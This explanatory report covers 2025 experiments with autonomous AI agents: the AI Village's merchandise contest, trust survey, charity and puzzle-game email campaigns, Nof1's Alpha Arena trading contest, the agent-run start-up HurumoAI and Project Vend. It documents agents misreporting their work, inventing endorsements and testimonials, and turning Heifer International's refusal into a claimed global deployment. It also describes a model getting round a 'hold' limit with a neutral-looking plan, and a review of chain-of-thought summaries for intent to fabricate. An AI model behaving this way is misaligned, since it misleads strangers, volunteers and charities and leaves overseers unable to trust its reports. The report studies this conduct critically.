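The event took place in a park on 18 June. Sage provided someone to stream it and left the agents to recruit a host. Opus emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both agreed to host, but Larissa Schiavo had already volunteered in response to a tweet by Sonnet. She read the story aloud from the agents' slides, and the audience voted on what should happen at each turning point. The agents had aimed for 100 attendees. *Season 2 Recap* counts 23, and the Claude-written summary on AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* estimates about 25.

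While Opus was trying to order pizza for the audience, a nearby group of runners who knew nothing of the agents' plans walked over and offered their leftover cheese pizzas. Anyone who saw only Opus's attempt to order and the food would have thought Opus had got the pizzas delivered. Binksmith similarly pointed out that the guests saw the parts of the event that worked but none of the weeks of dead ends.

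### The merchandise contest

For their third goal, the agents competed to make the most profit from an online shop. Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ran a shop from 26 June to 16 July. They could sell goods without money of their own because they used print-on-demand services, which make each item after a customer orders it. Binksmith provided his own details when a website required a legal person.

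On the second day, viewers began inventing market news. Under usernames such as "POTUS_live" and "SEC Squirrel", they announced a collapse in squirrel-related stocks and a boom in Japanese bears. Gemini had been planning a design of a neural network blooming like a flower. In AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, it recounts switching to a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print in response to what it called clear market demand. The site's editors note that Gemini was the only agent to sell anything based on the fake news.

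Other viewers were useful. When the button for creating a shop did nothing, Opus spent more than 75 minutes clicking, looking for bugs and trying other websites before a viewer discovered that the name it had chosen was too long. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a viewer also suggested that Opus speak as a villainous "dark overlord", which it did for days until Binksmith asked it to stop.

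Opus advertised by publishing more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post without an email address. Some promised a mystery discount of 38.5%. Another agent, o3, went through Opus's checkout, found no such discount and published its own article saying so. Opus carried on, treating the exposure as part of the mystery. This was false advertising to the public, though on a tiny scale.

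For most of the contest, Gemini treated its computer as broken. It emailed the help desk, ignored the reply, and then published a plea for help titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". One of the organisers found that it was mostly misclicking. Tekofsky suspects that its notes made things worse, because Gemini had recorded so many supposed faults that it treated further misclicks as faults too. She adds that with only one copy of Gemini in the Village, nobody can tell whether a fresh copy would have done the same.

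Binksmith announced the results on 16 July after checking the agents' accounts at Printful, the print-on-demand service. AI Digest's *Holiday* reproduces his message.

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

These figures add up to $979 in revenue and $255 in profit. Tekofsky's review of the year puts the agents' sales at $200, which is closer to the combined profit, so she may have meant profit. Binksmith's figures are safer to use because they came straight from the accounts.

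The agents' own counts were worse. Opus counted 40 orders for itself, and o3 counted none. AI Digest's page on the contest has a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning about inaccuracies. The summary repeats both mistakes and adds that Gemini never listed a product, when Gemini sold four. It appears to have relied on what the agents wrote in the chat. This is a problem for research on the Village in general, because its organisers depend on automatic summaries to get through the hours of recordings, and an agent's mistaken report can enter the history as fact.

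After the contest, customers complained mainly that most of the T-shirts came in only one size. The agents had not understood that they had to select each size separately. One viewer had bought an extra small, the only size on offer, and could not wear it. Opus thought it had fixed its own listing but later found that the shirt now came only in 5XL.

### Closing the chat

The organisers' accounts of when they closed the chat appear to conflict. Binksmith writes that any viewer could post from April to August 2025. Tekofsky writes that the team closed the chat to humans midway through the merchandise contest, and the editors' note in Gemini's article also places the change during the contest. Binksmith told the agents on 16 July that the chat was open again for their holiday before the next goal, which largely explains the difference. The team seems to have closed the chat to viewers while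 the agents worked and reopened it for at least one break. AI Digest lists another holiday from 13 August, which could account for Binksmith's later date.

Binksmith explains that the first agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed help from viewers. Better models could manage alone, and closing the chat let the team be more confident that an agent's strategy was its own. During the contest in particular, the editors wanted to see which strategies the agents would choose, and how well they would carry them out, without advice from the audience.

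By then the audience had affected nearly every result. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that people watching the agents were the main source of donations to the 2025 fundraiser, so the $1,984 raised depended on how much that audience enjoyed the show as well as on the agents' fundraising skill. The 2026 fundraiser, with stronger models and no viewers in the chat, raised $510. Tekofsky attributes part of the drop to AI agents no longer being a novelty, so the difference doesn't measure how much the chat added to donations.

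The viewers both helped and hindered the agents, so their effect can't simply be subtracted. One viewer offered to telephone a venue for the agents, and another told them that the European Union had banned squirrel merchandise. Sage didn't run a second Village without an audience for comparison. It did give some Village goals to a single agent working alone, and Tekofsky reports that these agents were typically about as effective as the whole group. She gives no figures, but this fits with Claude 3.7 Sonnet having run most of the fundraiser. It suggests that the agents added little to one another's work, but it doesn't show how much the viewers added.

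Some of the human help arguably counts as the agents' own achievement. Kokotajlo had wanted a test in which agents could recruit people, and almost any real job involves getting others to cooperate. Binksmith observed that viewers helped because they liked the agents, and he thinks an AI system could get a good deal done simply by being likeable and asking. Sonnet's tweet for a host is a good example, because Sonnet asked for a person and got one. The viewer who offered to make the phone call is a weaker example. Sonnet had emailed the organisers for help, and the viewer was there because Sage was broadcasting the agents' struggles, which would not happen for an agent working unseen in an office.

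The agents can be given more of the credit for results after the change, but not all of it, because Village viewers were still often the customers and readers of what the agents made, and the organisers still stepped in when an agent was badly stuck. The agents also kept their email addresses, so people outside could still write to them. They could still email anyone, including people who had never heard of the Village, and that autumn they began emailing charities.

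## Summer to November 2025: AI Village agents recruit volunteers and email charities

With viewers out of the chat, the AI Village's agents spent most of the summer on work that involved nobody outside the project. They designed a benchmark and tested themselves on it, competed at online games and held debates. They also overstated what they had done. According to Tekofsky's review of the year, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests after doing only a fraction of them. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported programming a controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no robot. Claude Opus 4.1, which joined in August, said it was winning at Mahjong without ever matching a single piece.

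At worst, these claims misled the other agents and people following the project. In September the organisers set a goal that required volunteers, and by late October the agents were emailing charities on their own initiative. Their claims then began to reach people who knew nothing about the Village.

### A study of how far people trust AI

On 8 September 2025, the organisers asked the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects within two weeks. The six agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4. They ran for three hours each weekday, or 30 hours in all.

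Tekofsky reports in *Research Robots* that the agents looked for questions on which an AI system might have unusual insight, and chose to study how trustworthy people find an AI's recommendations. GPT-5 turned the discussion into a complete plan, and the other agents went along with it.

Opus then made the plan much larger. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* includes a day-by-day summary, again written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the design varied three things at once, two of them in three versions and the other in two. This gave 18 possible treatments, or conditions (3 × 3 × 2). Each condition had five scenarios, so the agents needed 90 pieces of test material. Opus calculated that the study required 126 participants, seven per condition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added rooms, time slots and human experimenters, none of which existed.

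Tekofsky thought the design was good, but it required an in-person study, and the agents had no bodies or budget. On the fourth day Zak, one of the organisers, told them to stop documenting supposed software bugs, work out what they could do with a computer and an internet connection, and start.

### Promises the agents could not keep

The organisers were more worried about what the agents would tell volunteers. The plan promised payment, confidentiality and approval by an ethics board, which reviews research on people before it begins. The agents had no money to pay anyone and no ethics approval, and they could not offer confidentiality because the Village's work is public.

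The organisers normally avoid steering the agents, but this time they sent three messages to keep them from misleading participants. They suggested a design without these promises. On 16 September, Zak pointed out that the agents were still offering confidentiality. The agents deleted the offer and added a warning that anyone could read the responses.

In AI Digest's account, the agents made these corrections before the main recruitment, so most volunteers probably never saw the false promises. However, GPT-5 made its own survey on another website, promising payment and an ethics review board. It never showed the survey to a volunteer or to the other agents, apparently by luck, since it spent almost all its time helping o3 catalogue 26 imaginary bugs.

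Tekofsky thinks the false promises were unintentional, which is plausible. Consent forms for real studies routinely mention payment, confidentiality and ethics approval, so a model imitating them could produce the usual phrases without checking whether they were true. But volunteers rely on these promises when they decide whether to take part.

### Thirty-nine responses and nothing to compare

Opus built the survey in Typeform, an online survey service. The free version accepted only ten responses, so Zak upgraded the account to a $59-a-month plan. Opus tested the survey on itself, Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It concluded from the three responses that its sample was biased, because all the participants were young and preferred not to state their gender.

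The agents found it harder to recruit people. Reddit and Discord blocked them, LinkedIn's sign-in failed, and the confirmation email from the technology forum Hacker News never arrived. A human helper posted to one Discord server, although the agents had wanted posts on eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a large email campaign but had made up most of the addresses. Opus wrote personal messages to more than 25 professors at leading American universities and got almost no response.

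Thirty-nine people answered. Tekofsky credits Sonnet's emails and Twitter post. The post probably brought in most of the volunteers, since few of the emails can have reached anybody. This would also fit the sample, which was largely college-educated men aged 25 to 34, as one might expect of people who follow AI projects online. The organisers had reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers.

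On the last day, Opus exported the data and discovered that the survey had never assigned anybody to a condition. The survey collected the last digit of each participant's birth year, which the agents meant to use for random assignment, but none of them had built the step that turned the digit into a condition. The digit alone could not have filled all 18 conditions, because it has only ten possible values.

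An experiment of this kind must compare the answers of at least two groups that see different things. The agents did not assign participants to groups, so they had only one. Tekofsky first wrote that they forgot the experimental condition and later that the design lacked a control condition. Either way, the study could not show what makes people trust an AI system. Even if the agents had assigned participants, each of the 18 conditions would have had only about two people.

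Tekofsky notes that students running their first experiment often make similar mistakes, and that recruiting 39 people is an achievement. Gemini, whose accounts on three sites had been banned, listed the study's errors in a final report, so at least one agent could recognise them afterwards. The organisers stepped in over the false promises but let the agents continue with the faulty method. This was reasonable given that they wanted to see what agents do alone, because a false promise of payment deceives volunteers, whereas a badly designed survey wastes a few minutes of their time.

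### Three hundred emails

On 20 October, Binksmith gave the agents the goal "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents built a benefits screener, a website that tells people which welfare programmes they may qualify for. Opus's version worked and covered six countries and more than 15 programmes.

The agents then needed users. They had prepared a campaign on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them and no human helper was available. On 28 October, Gemini called for an immediate switch to emailing non-governmental organisations (NGOs), although it could not access its own email that day. The other agents contacted more than 50 organisations before the session ended.

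On 3 November, the agents began their next goal, which was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. They copied Connections, a New York Times game in which players sort 16 words into four related groups, and spent most of the first week getting their version online. In the second week they sent about 120 to 150 emails to games journalists, schools, technology publications and healthcare companies' staff wellness programmes, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*.

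Tekofsky reports about 300 attempted emails over two weeks for the two campaigns, all from Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. AI Digest's counts add up to about 200, perhaps because its AI-written summaries leave out some follow-ups. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. At one point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to work out why nobody was answering.

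Most of the 300 emails contained false statements, though Tekofsky gives no exact figure and does not say how many of those emails were delivered. At most a few dozen people read something untrue, mainly because the agents sent emails to invented addresses. An agent better at finding real addresses but no more careful about facts would have misled far more people.

The agents greatly overestimated their success. Haiku recorded all 60 of its emails to healthcare companies as delivered because none had bounced. It had guessed many of the addresses by putting "wellness@" in front of a company's web domain. But some mail systems accept messages for mailboxes that don't exist, so an email that doesn't bounce may not have reached anyone.

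The visitor figures suggest that a dozen or so recipients of the emails looked at the game. It had about 25 visitors by the end of the goal, and the agents attributed between 45% and 57% of the traffic to email. If those percentages apply to visitors, about 11 to 14 people came that way. The agents also claimed that 29% of the healthcare emails led to a click, which would mean about 17 clicks from 60 emails. Both estimates can be right only if some people clicked more than once.

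### How a refusal became an endorsement

Only one charity sent more than an automatic reply to the emails about the benefits screener. Two representatives of Heifer International, an American charity that works against hunger and poverty, declined in separate emails, one to Opus and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Opus correctly understood the reply it received. Heifer had told Sonnet 4.5 that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. In its chain of thought, Sonnet 4.5 noted that Heifer had declined but reasoned that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". Heifer had not said so. Someone there might have looked at the screener before refusing, but Sonnet 4.5 assumed that someone had.

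Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. The next emails used Heifer's name as social proof, and some told charities to respond "TODAY ONLY". Over the following messages, the four Claude models increasingly exaggerated the claim about Heifer.

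| Agent | What its emails claimed about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It found the tool "valuable" and had tested how fast it loaded; a senior director had tested it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other NGOs were joining |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It had adopted the tool and saw potential in it for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | It had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally" |

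Another agent in the Village, o3, had tested the loading speed, but Sonnet 4.5 credited the test to Heifer in an email to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Opus changed its story the most. It first understood the refusal correctly, then mixed in Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, and over tens of emails ended up claiming a worldwide launch.

AI Digest's own summary of the poverty goal still contains part of the false claim. It mentions a polite refusal from Heifer and adds that the charity "had at least reviewed the screener". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had drawn that conclusion as an agent, wrote the summary. Tekofsky, who read the replies, says Heifer did not tell the agents this.

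Heifer had politely answered an unsolicited email, and the agents then used its name to recommend a product it had turned down. This put Heifer at more risk than the people who received the emails. Tekofsky reports no sign that any other charity believed the agents, and no other charity replied. The organisers later told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

### What the chat and the notes explain

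The agents shared a chat but not their email, so Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could learn about Heifer's replies only from other agents' reports. They had no particular reason to doubt Sonnet 4.5, and its misreading spread through the chat, much as o3's claim to have a list of 93 contacts had in the spring, though no such list existed.

However, Opus's notes, which the scaffold put in every prompt, contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof and Opus's own record of the refusal. Tekofsky calls this doublethink, meaning that the model seemed to hold two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Opus may also have reasoned that Heifer had told Sonnet 4.5 something different, since two people had replied. That would explain why it accepted the claim that Heifer had validated the tool, but it would not explain the claim of a global deployment, which appears nowhere in its notes.

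The emails about the puzzle game are a rough comparison, because they involved no false report about Heifer, and the agents still made things up in them. Haiku wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Opus said that many teachers were using it as a daily warm-up, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials and user numbers. Sonnet 4.5 told the maker of the gaming channel Wanderbots that it had been following the channel for years. The shared chat therefore helps to explain why all the agents told the same story about Heifer, but it doesn't explain why they exaggerated.

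Most of the Claude models began accurately and departed from the facts after five to ten emails. This may be partly because an agent's prompt includes its recent actions. An agent writing its eighth email sees earlier ones, and if it treats a hopeful phrase in one of them as fact, the next email can build on it. A mistake saved in an agent's notes can have the same effect, but more slowly. Tekofsky doesn't test this idea, and it would not explain why Sonnet 4.5's first email about the game was already untrue.

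The drift also makes it hard to compare models. Gemini wrote only seven emails, all truthful, and Tekofsky suggests that it may be the most reliable model in the Village. But some Claude models started to go wrong at around their seventh email. GPT-5's seven emails already contained the Heifer claim and invented endorsements, which is somewhat stronger evidence that it differs from Gemini. Comparison is also limited because the Village still had only one copy of each model.

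### Searching the agents' reasoning for lies

An agent that says something false may be mistaken or lying. In laboratory experiments, models have written in their chain of thought that they intend to lie and then done so. Tekofsky looked for the same pattern in the Village. In a post published in the project's newsletter, AI Village, on 21 November 2025, she reported that the team had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing a clear case.

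The false emails prompted the team to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought. In February 2026, Tekofsky reported that the team had found 64 cases, about 0.06% of the summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did it. For example, agents reported web addresses that did not exist or actions they had never taken.

The two reports are compatible. In November, Tekofsky was describing what the team had happened to notice, and cases this rare are easy to miss. If the 64 cases were spread evenly, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen summaries would have had a 56% chance of finding none. Binksmith admits that the team misses a great deal of what happens in the Village. The review of the year also covers models that joined after the November post. Tekofsky gives no dates for the 64 cases, so some may have happened after that post.

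The two reports may also have counted slightly different things. In November, the test was whether an agent intended to lie, and in the later review it was whether an agent intended to fabricate. When o3 got stuck setting up a Twitter account, it openly proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. Tekofsky suspects that o3 often forgot such details were fake when it shortened its notes, and later presented them as real. If so, o3 may have intended to fabricate a detail without intending to lie, because it believed the detail by the time it passed it on.

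The review could miss deliberate falsehoods because the team searched summaries, which can leave out the one sentence that reveals an intention. The full chain of thought may not reveal it either. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's written reasoning can give a wrong picture of how it reached its answer, even on realistic questions with no attempt to bias it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025), a study of more than 9,000 test cases, found that models systematically failed to mention hints planted in questions that had influenced them. Neither study was about lying to strangers, but both suggest that a model's reasoning can leave out something that affected its behaviour.

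Some false claims by Village agents fall between an honest mistake and a lie the agent acknowledges in its reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented user numbers for the puzzle game, it wrote in its chain of thought that it was adding "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", but did not acknowledge that the numbers were false. A reviewer looking for an explicit intention to fabricate could reasonably leave this case out, although if a person did the same thing in a business email, it would be hard to call it a mistake.

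The 0.06% figure also does not measure how often the agents' false statements were deliberate. Many of the reasoning summaries concern matters such as which button to click, where there is nobody to deceive, and including them lowers the percentage. A majority of the about 300 outreach emails, or more than 150, contained something false. The review found 64 cases of a stated intention to fabricate across all the Village's work. Even if each case had concerned a different outreach email, more than half of the false emails would have had no such statement behind them. Anyone who relied on the agents' stated reasoning would have missed most of these emails, whereas checking the claims against Heifer's replies would have exposed the false endorsement at once.

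## Autumn 2025: trading accounts and a company staffed by agents

In October 2025, a company called Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency, going much further than Sage, which had not given its agents bank accounts. By then the journalist Evan Ratliff had spent several months running HurumoAI, a start-up whose other founders and staff were all agents that could use email, phone and Slack. Nof1 risked mostly its own money. Ratliff also spent some of his own, but his agents took up the time of investors, job applicants and a social network as well.

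### Six models in a live market

Nof1 named its contest Alpha Arena after "alpha", the traders' word for returns that beat the market. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the company wanted to know whether a language model could trade systematically with little guidance and no special training. It entered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-Max.

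The models traded on Hyperliquid, an online exchange that never closes and lets outsiders check every trade. They could buy and sell perpetual futures in six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin. A perpetual future is a contract that follows a coin's price and has no end date. A "long" position makes money if the price rises, and a "short" position makes money if it falls.

Every two or three minutes, the scaffold sent each model its instructions, recent prices, standard statistics about them and the state of its account. The model could open a long or short position, or hold or close an existing one. For a new position, it also chose the size and wrote an exit plan with prices for taking a profit and cutting a loss. Its only goal was to make as much money as possible. It had no news or web search and could not see its earlier decisions beyond the positions and exit plans still open. Nof1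 published the prompts that carried the market data, but not the standing instructions.

The season ended at 5 p.m. New York time on 3 November. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives 18 October as the start. A running clock in one of Nof1's published prompts implies a start on the evening of 17 October in New York, when it was already 18 October further east. Either way, the models traded for about 17 days.

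### How leverage enlarges a loss

Nof1 let the models trade with leverage, so they could control positions several times larger than the money they put down, called the margin. The exchange takes losses out of the margin.

One of Claude's trades shows how leverage magnifies losses. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude went long on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 per bitcoin, a position worth $66,976. It used 20x leverage, so it put down a twentieth of that, $3,349, as margin. If bitcoin had then fallen by 1%, Claude would have lost $670, which is 20% of the margin and 6.5% of the account. Without leverage, the same fall would have lost it $33 on $3,349 of bitcoin.

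The percentage of the margin lost is the fall in price multiplied by the leverage. A 5% fall would have wiped out Claude's margin, but the exchange would have closed the position by force before that. It listed the price for doing so as $103,972, a fall of 3.75%. Claude planned to sell if the price fell to $106,361, which would have limited the loss to $1,032, a tenth of the account.

Bitcoin rose 2.75%, and the position closed automatically the next day at Claude's target of $111,000. The trade earned about $1,844 before fees, or 55% of the margin. Just before the sale, Claude's account was 23% above its starting value. Two weeks later, it had lost at least 30% of its original stake.

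### The final balances

Only Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek finished with a profit. ForkLog took its balances from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, while Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reported each model's gain or loss. The two sets of figures differ for all four losing models.

| Model | Balance posted by the founder | Balance implied by the reported gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
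| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also gives GPT-5's loss as 63%, and ForkLog notes that the contest's website showed worse figures than the founder's post. The two sets of figures may have been recorded at different times, since the value of an open position keeps changing. By either set, the six accounts together lost between $16,800 and $17,700 of the original $60,000.

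Trading fees caused some of the losses. In early test runs, the models kept taking profits smaller than the fees, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. Gemini still made 238 trades during the season, about 14 a day, while Claude made 38.

### Why 17 days cannot separate skill from luck

A trader's result depends on both good decisions and chance price movements. The average earnings from good decisions grow in proportion to time, but chance gains and losses partly cancel out, so their typical size grows only with the square root of time. A contest therefore has to run for a long time before skill outweighs luck in the results.

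The Sharpe ratio, which the scaffold showed the models at every turn, can be used to quantify this. It divides a trader's average return, above what a safe investment would pay, by how much the returns vary. Suppose a trader has an annual ratio of 2, which would be excellent for a professional fund. Over a full year, the trader's expected gain would be twice the typical swing due to chance (one standard deviation). The ratio scales with the square root of time, so over the 17-day season the expected gain would be only 2 × √(17/365), or 0.43 times the typical swing. If returns follow a bell curve, this trader would lose money in about one season out of three, while a trader with no skill would lose money in one out of two, before fees.

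Leverage makes results arrive faster, as Nof1 argued, but it multiplies lucky gains as well as skilful ones, so it does not make skill easier to see. It also means that whichever model bets most heavily is likely to finish near the top or the bottom. Qwen3-Max, the winner, consistently took the largest positions, often several times those of GPT-5 and Gemini. ForkLog reports that DeepSeek at one point led with more than $13,000 in net earnings but kept only $489 of it. If the season had ended that day, it would have had a different winner and a far larger winning profit.

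Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck, said its rankings had changed from one test run to another, and listed the short period and small sample among the season's flaws. Ross, in *Zero alpha*, wrote that the idea seems "a bit crazy" on its face to anyone who has developed trading algorithms. Testing models on years of past prices would supply far more data, but a language model may have read about those years in training. A live market therefore has an advantage if the test runs for long enough.

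The next season, 1.5, began on 19 November, according to Struct's *Will xAI's Grok 4 win the Alpha Arena Season 1.5 competition*. This time eight models traded American shares in four contests over about two weeks. The winner was a model that Nof1 had entered anonymously and later revealed to be Grok 4.20. It gained 12% on average and made money in all four contests, according to the founder's post in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*.

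Profits in all four contests could be luck. If every result were a coin toss, a given model would profit in all four one time in 16, and at least one of eight models would do so about 40% of the time. The contests also ran during the same two weeks, so a model that happened to guess the market's direction could profit in all of them.

GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third. The top three models came from xAI, OpenAI and Google, whose models had finished in the bottom three places in the first season. Perhaps the newer models were much better, or shares suited them more than cryptocurrency did. The reversal could also be mostly luck, and two short seasons are too few to tell which explanation is right. It is likewise unclear how much luck contributed to Project Vend's later profits, since they come from a single shop.

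By May 2026, Nof1 was still preparing a second full season, in which models would be able to search the web, think for longer and take several steps before trading. Azhang told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that handing a language model money and letting it trade was not yet a realistic option. Jim Moran, who writes an investment blog, thought that most public experiments of this kind were still too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

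### What the trading prompts revealed

Nof1 learned more from how the models behaved than from their balances. Each model made thousands of decisions, and some habits recurred across runs. Claude almost never went short. Qwen3-Max reported the highest confidence in its trades and GPT-5 the lowest, but confidence seemed unrelated to results.

Small details of the scaffold had large effects. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite a note explaining the arrangement, so they mistook a rising market for a falling one. Nof1 fixed the problem by reversing the list. Models also had trouble with their own plans. A smaller Qwen model bought at $4,463.70 and planned to sell after a 0.5% gain, but wrote down a target of $4,477.47 instead of about $4,486. It later identified the error but hesitated and did not take its profit.

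One Nof1 test produced a mismatch between reasoning and behaviour like those in the AI Village. Nof1 temporarily forbade models to choose "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash complained about the limit in its chain of thought, then used another command to file a new trading plan, with a neutral explanation in the field that Nof1 would see. This reset the count, and the model went back to holding without breaking the wording of the rule. The workaround was seen in one model in one version of the scaffold, but an investor reading the official explanation would not have known about it.

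### A start-up with one human founder

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, speculated that one person with many AI agents would soon run a billion-dollar company. Ratliff set out to test the idea for the second season of his podcast, Shell Game, according to Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI* (2025).

Ratliff began building HurumoAI in June 2025 with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher. He describes the work in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs* (2026), a podcast interview. The agents ran on a mix of models and commercial services. Kyle Law was chief executive, Megan Flores ran sales and marketing, and others handled technology and human resources. In Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO*, Ratliff says he created a fifth agent, Tyler, because he liked the voice, and that Tyler had nothing to sell.

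Ratliff had hoped the agents might build the company by themselves. They did nothing until an email, a calendar alert or a message prompted them, and then they had trouble stopping. One agent would mention a weekend hike on Slack, another would say it loved that trail, and each message set off more replies until the account ran out of credit. Bohacek eventually wrote a program for meetings that gave each agent a fixed number of turns.

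The agents often lacked the context to judge what they saw. Ratliff once logged in to Megan's email from his phone, which triggered a security alert. Without being told to, Megan contacted Kyle, and the two agents spoke by phone, decided there had been a breach and began telling everyone to change their passwords. A human colleague would probably have first asked whether anyone had just logged in.

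### Invented pasts and invented work

Each agent's memory was a Google document that recorded everything it did and said. Ratliff started Kyle's with a few lines about a person with a technology background who got up at 6 a.m. to check the markets. When he asked Kyle to say more about itself, it claimed to have studied at Stanford and worked at two start-ups. The document recorded the claim, Kyle read it there in later conversations and repeated it, and each repetition added another entry. By early 2026, Kyle's memory was about 300 pages long. The Village's agents had kept referring to their imaginary mailing list in much the same way.

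Outsiders could also plant memories. Ratliff found that an agent would accept almost any stranger's claim to know it. If someone mentioned a holiday they had supposedly taken with the agent, it would reply warmly about the trip and might then share confidential company information.

The agents also phoned Ratliff to report progress that had not happened, including user tests that nobody had run. He estimates in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that about 10% of what they told him was made up.

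The agents designed a logo, built a website and released Sloth Surf, an app that watches videos or browses the web for people tempted to procrastinate, then emails them a summary. Ratliff says that he wrote none of the code and that thousands of people use it. He suggests that agents do better at programming than at office work because code either runs or it doesn't. He could test the app, but not what he heard in a phone call about user research.

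Ratliff is a sceptical witness, but he was making a funny podcast and admits that, for the story's sake, he partly hoped Kyle would make mistakes. He also warns that nobody can judge an experiment like Project Vend without the full instructions, because a few words in a prompt can change how an agent behaves. The same warning applies to Alpha Arena, whose instructions are unpublished, and to HurumoAI, where Ratliff wrote the roles and a line about early rising came to define Kyle's personality.

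### Investors, LinkedIn and an intern

When Ratliff asked, Kyle could find hundreds of investors interested in AI, compile their addresses and send each one a tailored pitch in about 15 minutes. The pitch said that AI had co-founded the company and was leading it. Some addresses were wrong, and some investors wrote back to ask where Kyle had found theirs and to have it removed. Kyle had some good conversations, by Ratliff's account, but raised no money.

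The agents set up their own profiles on LinkedIn, whose rules forbid bots. LinkedIn soon banned all of them except Kyle, whose posts of start-up advice attracted more than 300 connections. Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of them knew Kyle was an AI agent. LinkedIn's marketing staff, who had heard the podcast, then invited Kyle and Ratliff to speak by video to more than 500 employees. LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day.

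HurumoAI also hired a person, Julia, to work part-time on social media. An AI avatar interviewed the applicants by video, and all of them knew they would be working with agents. Julia's boss, an agent called Megan, forgot conversations they had just had. If Julia said something was finished, Megan was pleased, even when it couldn't find the work. Julia eventually left. Megan later wrote to tell her about a public holiday that had already passed, which led to her being rehired. Ratliff paid her for little work, but he doesn't assume she was taking advantage, since her managers were also telling her things that were untrue.

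### Who bore the cost

Nof1 paid for Alpha Arena's losses. The traders on the other side of its bets had chosen to be in that market, and they gained from the models' mistakes. Spectators who risked money also did so by choice. Struct's page shows 199 people trading on which model would win season 1.5, and blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* reports that Nof1 published the models' wallet addresses, so others could have copied their trades.

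Ratliff paid for HurumoAI's software and Julia's wages. Julia and the other applicants had agreed to deal with agents, but the investors had not. If 300 investors each spent half a minute on Kyle's email, they lost two and a half hours in total to emails that took Kyle a quarter of an hour. Nof1 lost money whenever a model traded badly, but an unwanted pitch cost Ratliff almost nothing, so he had little financial reason to send fewer.

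## Second half of 2025: Project Vend's second phase and the Wall Street Journal test

In the second half of 2025, Claudius was still running the shop in Anthropic's office. In its first month it had lost about a fifth of its money by handing out discounts and selling metal cubes below cost. On 18 December 2025, Anthropic published a second account, *Project Vend: Phase two*. By then the shop was mostly making money and dealt well with customers who acted in good faith, but it was still easy to trick. Anthropic had also lent the agents to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters put the business into debt in three weeks.

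### What changed and what stayed the same

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the shop all year, so the two phases are not sharply separated. The table lists the main changes.

| Change | What it gave the shop |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, replacing Sonnet 3.7 | A more capable model |
| Purchase costs always visible in the stock records | A way to notice a price below cost |
| A customer relationship management system | Records of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
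| A web browser and deeper search | Prices and delivery times from suppliers' own websites |
| Payment links | Payment before Claudius ordered the goods |
| Reminders and feedback forms | Help with following up |
| A CEO agent and a merchandise agent | Supervision, and custom goods |
| A second machine in San Francisco, and machines in New York and London | More customers |

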